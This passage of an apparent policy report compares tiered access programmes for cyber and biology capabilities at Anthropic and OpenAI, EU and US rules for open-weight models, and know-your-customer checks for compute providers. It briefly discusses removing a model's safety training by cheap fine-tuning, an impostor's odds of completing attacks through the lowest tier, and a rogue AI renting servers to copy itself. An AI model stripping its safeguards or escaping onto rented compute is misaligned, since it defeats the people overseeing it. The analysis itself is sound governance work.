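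Applicants for this tier need fairly little evidence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* says that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, though the help page does not list such a record among the things to prepare. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will extend its requirement for phishing-resistant authentication to Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived API keys.

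Red Team Access also allows users to write exploits and build offensive tools. It is meant for red teams, which imitate real attackers to test an organisation's defences. Because a criminal would ask for much the same things, Anthropic wants stronger evidence that the applicant is a professional.

An in-house team must show that its employer takes security seriously, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an audited standard for managing information security) or a scheme that pays for bug reports and has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs proof of skill, such as professional certifications, conference talks or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements except the one about the employer's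 security programme.

A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as accreditation from a body like CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), or a recent credit for finding a flaw, recorded in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Smaller firms without any of these must meet a longer list of requirements. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval for any firm.

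Help Net Security reports that Anthropic still blocks approved red teams in real time from actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, including flight operating systems, power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money to each other. The applicant must show that it has permission to test such systems and describe what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic and the US government review every application together. Anthropic says running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and that Defense Access suits most operators.

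That makes it slightly odd that Anthropic is moving all existing Glasswing members into this tier. It chose many of them because they maintain widely used software, and they used Mythos mainly to find flaws in their own code. Defense or Red Team Access would seem enough for much of that work under the criteria for new applicants. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing members also need no new approval for the models they already use. The arrangement is understandable, since removing partners' access mid-project would slow repairs, but two organisations in the same tier may have passed quite different tests.

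### Conditions that apply in every tier

Some restrictions remain at every tier. Anthropic prohibits six things for all users in the programme: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a security firm in the top tier still faces the ordinary restrictions on biology.

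With one exception, everyone in the programme must also let Anthropic retain their prompts and outputs so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can use the programme with zero data retention, but only for their own internal work.

Banks, hospitals and other organisations with confidential data may dislike this condition. Anthropic plans to offer them Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic says that the system can still detect misuse, but that by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This protects privacy well and should also help against a rogue employee or a stolen account. It looks weaker against misuse by the organisation itself, because the people reviewing the alerts work for it.

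The rules on records also depend on where a customer gets the model. Customers who use the programme through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of flagged use, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption.

The rule that probably causes security companies the most trouble is that approval covers only internal use, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An organisation that wants to serve customers must get a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

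- Managed service: the organisation's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- Constrained product: customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only under Defense Access and with data retention on.
- Unconstrained product: customers can, for instance, send prompts to the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet take applications for these.

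An organisation that serves customers without this approval breaks the terms, and Anthropic may remove it from the programme. The rule makes sense because Anthropic has vetted the organisation but not its customers. If an approved organisation could resell the model freely, anyone who paid it could use the tier.

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm has six employees and has been in business for three years. It has no accreditation, and no CVE entry credits it with finding a flaw. The firm wants Red Team Access because Claude keeps refusing to write exploits for its tests.

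The firm uses Claude on a Team plan, which is eligible only for Defense Access, so it has to open an account on the Enterprise plan or on Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers. It should do this before applying, because approval does not carry over between accounts. An administrator then submits one application for the whole firm and verifies both their own identity and the business.

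Because the firm has none of the single proofs, Anthropic asks it for four things:

- A business registration at least one year old.
- Public information about its testing services, for which its own website will do.
- At least two testers with offensive security certifications.
- A redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

A working firm should have most of these already. The requirement for a second certified tester could be a problem for a very small firm, and a person who works alone cannot meet it. However, a one-person company with a recent CVE credit in its own name could apply as an established firm and skip the whole list. It is a little surprising that a CVE credit can replace all four items. The credit shows that somebody at the company found a real flaw, but it is much weaker evidence that the company gets permission before it tests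 a client's systems.

The firm must also attest that it has the security controls for the tier, and Anthropic relies on that statement. The controls may well be the most expensive requirement for a six-person firm, which would have to run background checks, control what its network can send out, and provide company devices to testers who use their own laptops.

The firm cannot edit or withdraw its application after submitting it. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for the rest of the review, so it can start analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities in its own systems. The target review time for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer.

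After approval, the administrator still has to set up a separate workspace on the Console, turn off API keys there and add the testers. Only people on the team named in the application may join, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit of 75. A large firm could reach that limit by accident, and every workspace then loses its access until the number falls.

The firm now has Red Team Access but cannot yet use it for clients. To do that, it registers its testing as a managed service, explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. If the firm waits for its Red Team approval before registering, the whole process takes at least three weeks at the target speeds.

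The firm can then test a client's network and deliver a report that its staff have checked, but it cannot hand over the raw output or let the client try the model. The exemption from data retention covers only internal work, so Anthropic would apparently keep records of these tests, which might include flaws the client has not fixed yet. The firm should probably agree on this with the client beforehand. Every tier prohibits denial-of-service attacks, so the firm will have to use another tool to test whether the client's website would survive a flood of traffic.

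If Anthropic rejects the firm's application, the firm keeps any lower tier it has received and may reapply after seven days. Reapplying that soon mainly helps applicants who used the wrong account or have found better evidence.

### What Anthropic's own test found

Anthropic checked the new tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 10 challenges five times at each access level. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

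At the first three levels, an ordinary customer makes no progress on an attack, a defender rarely completes one, and a red team can work without interruption. The 16 failures under Red Team Access seem to have come from the model's limits, because the safeguards never intervened.

The test does not show what separates the top two tiers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which the outlet treats as the result for Specialized Access. The Red Team result was 34 out of 50, or 68%. Anthropic blocks red teams from some actions that it allows in the Specialized tier, but the 10 challenges presumably did not require them. A test of the difference would have to include tasks that do, such as attacking the safety system of a simulated power station.

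The four successes under Defense Access matter because this tier is the easiest to enter. If an impostor got in and each attempted attack had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 57% chance of at least one success. The attempts are probably not independent, since all four successes could have come from one or two challenges that looked harmless. The impostor would also leave a trail of blocked requests, so Anthropic has good reason to insist on keeping records.

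Anthropic ran this test on its own safeguards and has an interest in a good result. All 50 attempts were attacks, so the test does not measure how often the Defense safeguards interfere with honest defensive work. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into some refusals and blocks on work their tier permits.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers, and users in the highest ones got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that could, among other things, analyse compiled software without the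 source code.

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different ideas about who should get access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Their approaches have since become more alike, as Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for organisations.

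OpenAI also tightened account security as its models became more permissive. From 1 June, it required individuals who used its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had originally trained mainly to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the new version was meant to be more capable too. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Vetted users therefore got a slightly more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

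By the end of November, the tiers had new names. They are now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and is open only to businesses, apart from a few individual exceptions. What a holder gets depends on the model as well as the tier:

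| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
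| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, but only with a separate approval for this model |

An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue therefore gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra faces the same safeguards as someone who never applied. A tier like this can lose value even if nobody revokes it, because each new model may come out with standard safeguards for its holders. Anthropic's three tiers, by contrast, all include the same models and differ in how much the safeguards let through.

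GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and is in effect a tier above Daybreak Red, so turning on Red does not grant access to it. OpenAI also verifies that the organisation has the required security set-up. For instance, API requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list. An organisation that uses zero data retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

After approval for either tier, the ordinary safeguards stay in place until someone changes the settings. An administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects, and a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding app, then switches it on when a task needs it. This precaution seems sensible because employees don't need a permissive model for ordinary programming, and a thief who takes over an account without Daybreak gets only the standard model.

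OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about what an applicant has to prove. It may ask about the organisation, its security skills and its planned work. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria that OpenAI wanted in April, because a reviewer has to judge how useful the applicant is to everybody else. A small testing firm could make a decent guess from Anthropic's list about whether it would be accepted, but with OpenAI it would mostly have to apply to find out.

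The small firm might have an easier time once it was approved, though. OpenAI lets holders test other people's systems if they have explicit permission, and it does not mention a separate approval for each testing service. But it also describes Daybreak as for internal use only, so a firm that tests clients' systems would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on that permission. OpenAI forbids holders to resell access or build Daybreak into products for customers, and it directs companies that want to do either to a partner programme.

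### Getting the results without the model

Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without going through these checks, as long as they don't control it. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes, has run on Mythos since August 2026. Customers on the Enterprise plan can use the product on code they own. They see the flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos for anything else, and a person has to approve every fix.

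Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards something harmful. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives that user much less opportunity to do that. On this principle, Anthropic is helping security companies build Mythos into their own tools.

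This is a milder version of the IAPS scheme in which an operator runs the model for others. It could reach hospitals and water utilities through the security products that many of them already buy. Some risk remains because an attacker could also use a list of flaws, so the product has to make sure that customers own the code they submit.

### Trusted access in biology

Biological knowledge, like cyber skills, can help or harm, so the ordinary safeguards restrict it too. Anthropic said in September that its latest biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions about medicine and basic biology 85% less often than those it launched with Fable 5. Questions about life sciences research and development still went to its Opus models.

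Scientists who need fewer restrictions can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research, and its other safeguards stay in place. The first participants had joined by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life science researchers can now apply for that model's advanced capabilities through the same programme.

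OpenAI has two main routes, which again depend on the model, and buying a subscription is not enough for either. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its general models for legitimate biological work if they give details about themselves and their plans. For frontier research, it directs them to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences. Companies with a Business or Enterprise agreement can request GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes another route for academic laboratories at US universities.

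OpenAI also favours some users of GPT-Rosalind because their work would protect other people. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme in which OpenAI pays for trusted developers' use of the model to build tools that help society prepare for biological threats. Anthropic similarly gave credits to its Glasswing partners.

People working alone have fewer options in biology than in cybersecurity. An individual can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's main biology routes are for organisations and university laboratories. There is a reasonable case for this, because scientists in a laboratory usually have colleagues, safety officers and funders who know what they are doing, while a person at home may have none of these. But it disadvantages independent researchers, who may have good reasons for their questions and no institution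 to vouch for them.

Reviewers in biology also can't rely on the owner's consent, one of the most useful checks in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner agreed to the test, which largely establishes that the work is legitimate. Nobody owns influenza, so nobody can give a scientist permission to make it spread more easily. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for GPT-Rosalind, starts instead with whether the organisation does legitimate scientific research, which a reviewer has to judge from the institution and its description of the project.

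## What duties come with publishing a model's weights?

People who download a model from a public web page do not have to pass any of these checks. The law puts most duties on the developer that publishes the weights, and the licence can add some for users. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. The Act requires less from providers of some open models than from providers of closed ones, whereas under most tier proposals a developer would have to be more cautious when it is about to give up control of a model.

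### What the EU waives for open models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the rules cover. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute, so the rules also cover models much smaller than frontier models. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

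The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, requires a provider to do four things:

- Keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give this to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have reserved their rights.
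- Publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

A provider that releases a model as free and open-source is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The reason, given in *Recital 104* of the Act's preamble, is that published weights and design information already provide transparency but do not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

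| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers from elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
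| Evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning about transparency holds for only some of the waived duties. Weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it found, and the developer no longer has to document those results. An outsider can test the published model but cannot learn whether the developer noticed a problem and released the model anyway. This hardly matters for a weak model, but it matters more for one just below the systemic-risk threshold, because only tests run before release can change the decision to publish.

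A separate exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model must therefore follow the Act's rules even if it makes the product free and open source.

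### Which licences count as open source

Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission wants the licence to let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users.

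That last condition rules out Meta's Llama licences, which require a company to ask for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. This requirement affects very few companies, but under the guidelines a model loses the exemption if its licence withholds even one of the required rights.

The developer cannot charge for the model either. Letting academics use it for free but requiring businesses to pay counts as charging, and so does offering it only on the developer's own website with paid advertisements. The developer may sell optional support if the model works without it.

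The Commission allows some restrictions for safety. A developer may verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The developer may use any personal data from verification only for the model's security, not for commercial gain. The licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

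However, the exemption legally requires that approved users be free to pass the model on. A developer can therefore check everyone who downloads from its own page, but not the people who get a copy from them. Solaiman saw this redistribution as a practical weakness of gated downloads.

Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and put it on the EU market. The first lets anybody download it under the permissive MIT licence. The second worries about misuse, so it sends the weights only to approved researchers, who may not share them. Both need a copyright policy and a training summary, but the second also needs technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. The more cautious laboratory therefore has more paperwork, which is the opposite of what a tier scheme is meant to achieve. The effect is probably small, since few developers would choose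 a release method to avoid two documents. The Commission could still remove it by letting developers keep the open-source exemption when they restrict redistribution for good safety reasons.

### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced general-purpose models, which could do large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties also apply to developers of open-source models in this category.

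The developer must estimate how much computing the training will use before the main run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model to a current standard. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, this includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

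A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, for instance because training went badly and the model is mediocre. But the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. This rule is sensible for any model, and especially for one with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change over time. A developer that publishes weights a year behind the frontier might therefore also argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. This could become a problem, because the model may be just as able to help an attacker as one that was clearly in the category a year earlier. The Commission could still reject the argument or designate the model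 on its own initiative, and the developer bears the burden of proof if its model meets the 10^25 threshold.

People who alter a published model rarely become responsible for it under these rules. The Commission treats them as providers if their changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and it expects few to do so at present. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that would mean more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. Lermen and colleagues' cheap removal of safety training used far less. Somebody who removes a new model's safety training in the same way takes on none of a provider's duties, though they may break other laws by misusing the model.

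The Commission bases this rule on the view that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including those that remove refusals with little compute. If so, testing only the published model would not be enough.

### How a publisher can manage risks it cannot monitor

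The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Once a provider publishes the weights, it loses most of its means of doing so, though it can still test its own copy and watch for reports of misuse.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, covers the publication of weights mostly through decisions developers make before release. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to take account of how they plan to distribute a model, and to use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning as well as cleverly worded prompts. Its examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access in stages, and not publishing the weights at first. Developers who follow the Code must also protect the weights from theft, but only until they publish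 or delete them.

The demand for safeguards that survive fine-tuning is much harder to meet with open weights, because the developer cannot switch fine-tuning off. It has to remove the dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain biology papers out of the training data, or show that the fine-tuned model still could not do serious harm. If it can do neither, the Code's more realistic option is to delay releasing the weights.

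Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to test the model. The EU intends to replace the Code with formal technical standards.

### State and federal rules in the United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It looked at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. NTIA was judging the models of 2024, so its recommendation is little help in deciding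 whether a developer should publish a model that can write working exploits in 2026.

Congress has not turned that advice into law, and the federal review framework of June 2026 is voluntary, but several states have passed their own laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 with other bills and with the EU's Code. All three laws require developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, take measures to reduce it, and publish a safety framework that explains how they do so.

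The main differences that CSIS identifies between the laws and bills are whom they regulate, how large a model or company has to be, which risks they include, and how they define a catastrophe. None of these concerns how a developer releases its model. Coverage under the US bills usually depends on training compute together with spending or revenue. On this evidence, a large developer has much the same duties whether it sells access to a model or publishes the weights, though a definition somewhere in the statutes could still matter for open weights.

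The same duty can still require very different things in practice. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A company that hosts its model may find misuse in its own records, while one that published the weights may first learn of it from the news. Security rules protect unreleased weights from theft, so they do little after publication. But the outside evaluations that Illinois requires should be easier for an open model, because evaluators can work on their own copy.

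An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated open models much more harshly. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives (copies and modified versions) if these exceeded certain risk levels. No developer could shut down copies on thousands of private computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan leave out the shutdown duty.

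Under the federal law proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system should consider the model's "distribution mode" and who had "material control". The distribution mode is how the developer provides the model: open weights; open source, with the code and training data included; hosted access; or installation on a device. A person has material control only if they have both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that led to the harm.

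Suppose a company downloads a model, removes its refusals and sells access to the modified model, and a customer uses it to attack a hospital. The company had material control because it ran the service and could have stopped it, while the original developer had no material control over that service. This should help the developer in court, but it would not settle the case, because the draft creates no presumption for or against anyone. The hospital could still argue that the developer was careless to publish the weights.

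The draft assigns transparency duties regardless of how a developer distributes its models. Any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over three years must publish a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer stages access and whether it can shut down hosted copies. If minors may use its products, a developer with at least 25 million monthly US users must publish a description of how its model should behave.

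Publishing a model's weights can indirectly spare its developer from having to publish the description, because Ball counts as users only people who log in to the developer's own system or send it API requests. If 30 million people ran a model on their own computers and nobody used the developer's service, the developer would have no monthly users. It would have to publish the description only if it had designed the model mainly for children. The omission is understandable, since a developer cannot count private copies, but it leaves the most widely copied models with a lighter duty than a popular app.

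### What licences require

A licence can set conditions that the law does not. Licences for open-weight models range from the MIT licence, which permits almost everything, to licences that ban particular uses or customers. A ban on military use, like Meta's, works like an access tier because it gives people different rights depending on what they want to do.

Restrictive licences were becoming less common for a time. According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), developers used to write their own often, including for Llama and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B. DeepSeek also used its own licence for V3 but switched to MIT with R1. In 2025, many developers, most of them Chinese, adopted MIT or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0.

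In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. This short staged release was fairly sensible, although two weeks is not long to find out what people can do with a model after fine-tuning.

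Z.ai then reportedly added an unusual condition to the licence. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the technology company noze, which examined the licence file, describes the text as almost identical to the MIT licence except for one clause. The clause applies to businesses that host the model for others and give them meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Companies that only build the model into particular features of a product are exempt.

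There is a reasonable case for regulating hosts, because the operator of an open-weight model on a cloud service can keep records, filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. One review of a large cloud company could also affect thousands of its customers.

But the revenue threshold seems badly matched to the risk. A hosting company with $50 million in revenue and no security staff can offer GLM-5.3 without a review, while a large cloud provider with a large security department needs one. The requirement does not cover a criminal who runs the model on private hardware. Nor does noze's account mention any duty for the host to verify its customers or monitor them after the review.

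The clause also does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September, noze found 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the larger model, so more than four-fifths of the downloads came without the clause.

The larger model would probably fail the EU's test for open source, because its revenue threshold closely resembles the user thresholds that the Commission rejects. The guidelines allow safety measures in principle, and Z.ai might call the clause one, but a review is hard to describe as an objective criterion when the licensor chooses its content. According to noze, the clause also keeps the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, the best-known standard for open-source software.

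A gated download imposes conditions before the applicant gets the file. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recreates the application form for a GLM-5.3 partner scheme. A visitor logs in, reads the conditions and asks for access, and somebody reviews the request by hand. The site can easily handle the login and the request, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the applicant is trustworthy and what the applicant may do with the copy.

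### Can capability levels reconcile the two approaches?

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders see more of the model and gives the developer less control over it. The EU lightens some duties because of the added visibility, while tier proposals add duties because of the reduced control.

They conflict less if the duties depend on capability. Losing control of a weak model does little damage, so the law can accept openness in place of some paperwork. Openness does not make up for the danger of a very capable model, so its developer should have to show that publication is safe. The AI Act already follows this pattern by denying the exemption to models with systemic risk, and Toh and Jain's tiers follow it too.

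The EU sets one compute threshold for open and closed models. Above it, both face the same requirements, and the EU does not ban publication outright. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for models that the developer plans to publish. Under the EU rules, a developer of open weights has no extra duties for being unable to intervene after publication, although it must take that inability into account when it assesses the risk.

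A lower compute threshold for open weights, say 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be easy to write into law but would cover many harmless models. It could also miss gains made after the main training run. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training.

The Commission's broad definition of a model could help, because its guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. If the base model had systemic risk, the developer would have to keep assessing each new version. For models below the threshold that perform near the frontier in cybersecurity or biology, the Act could require a short record of tests for dangerous abilities, including tests after fine-tuning, before the developer publishes the weights. Most open models would keep their exemption, and the record would restore the part of the documentation that weights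 cannot replace.

Supporters of open release fairly object that these tests cost money, and that a start-up or university can afford them less easily than OpenAI or Google. If the duties become too heavy, only large companies will publish strong models, or nobody will, and outsiders will lose the ability to check them. Public evaluators could reduce the cost by running the tests for small developers. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that AI safety institutes might do this when they set the standards.

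Capability levels also don't determine who should have the duties after publication. The developer knows the model best but cannot control the copies, and most people who alter them fall outside the EU's definition of a provider. A company that hosts an open model for others can still see the requests and refuse service, so it is the most practical party to give duties such as checking customers and keeping records. Z.ai's clause covers the largest of these hosts, but only through a private contract and a review on Z.ai's own terms.

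## Can access to computing power be tiered as well?

Anyone who hosts a large open-weight model needs specialised chips, which many companies rent from a cloud provider. The provider can cut off a customer regardless of which model the customer runs or what the model's licence allows. Governments could therefore attach conditions to computing power ("compute") as well as to models. Small users might rent chips with few checks, while a customer that wanted enough chips to train a frontier model would first have to prove its identity.

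Compute is in some ways easier to control than weights. A chip is a physical object, so nobody can copy it over the internet. Providers bill by the hour, so they already know how many chips each customer uses. Few companies can supply enough for frontier training. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples.

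They also argue that renting out chips leaves a government with more control than exporting them. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot take it back, and the buyer can combine it with others. A provider that rents out the chip can cut off access at any time. The difference between a hosted model and published weights is much the same.

### A know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers

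Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require something similar of cloud providers, which at the time had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. The scheme works like this:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured as the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount that trained GPT-4 and reviewing the figure regularly.
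2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks its identity. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and personal details of the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider compares these with government registries.
3. The customer describes in general terms what the compute is for. The provider then watches for large changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
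4. The provider keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away.
5. It reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Warning signs include unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the leading models need.
6. It refuses service where the rules require it. For example, the government could forbid providers to sell above-threshold compute without a licence to companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations under export restrictions.

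A regulator could also order a provider to pause service to a customer, and fine providers that ignored the rules. Banking history suggests that the fines would matter. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and help enforce the rules. To verify what customers do, they would check identities, classify workloads (for instance, as training or as running a finished model), and account for the compute used. A provider that did all three could tell a regulator that a known company had probably trained a model of a certain size, but not what the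 model was able to do.

Egan and Heim also wanted the check to confirm that the customer was a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent computers for itself. This aim seems sensible, but a threshold meant for frontier training would rarely achieve it, because an agent that copied itself onto a few rented servers would use far too little compute to trigger the check.

### What a provider would notice

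The 2023 US executive order used 10^26 FLOP as its main reporting threshold for models. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. A training run of that size, spread over 100 days, would need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

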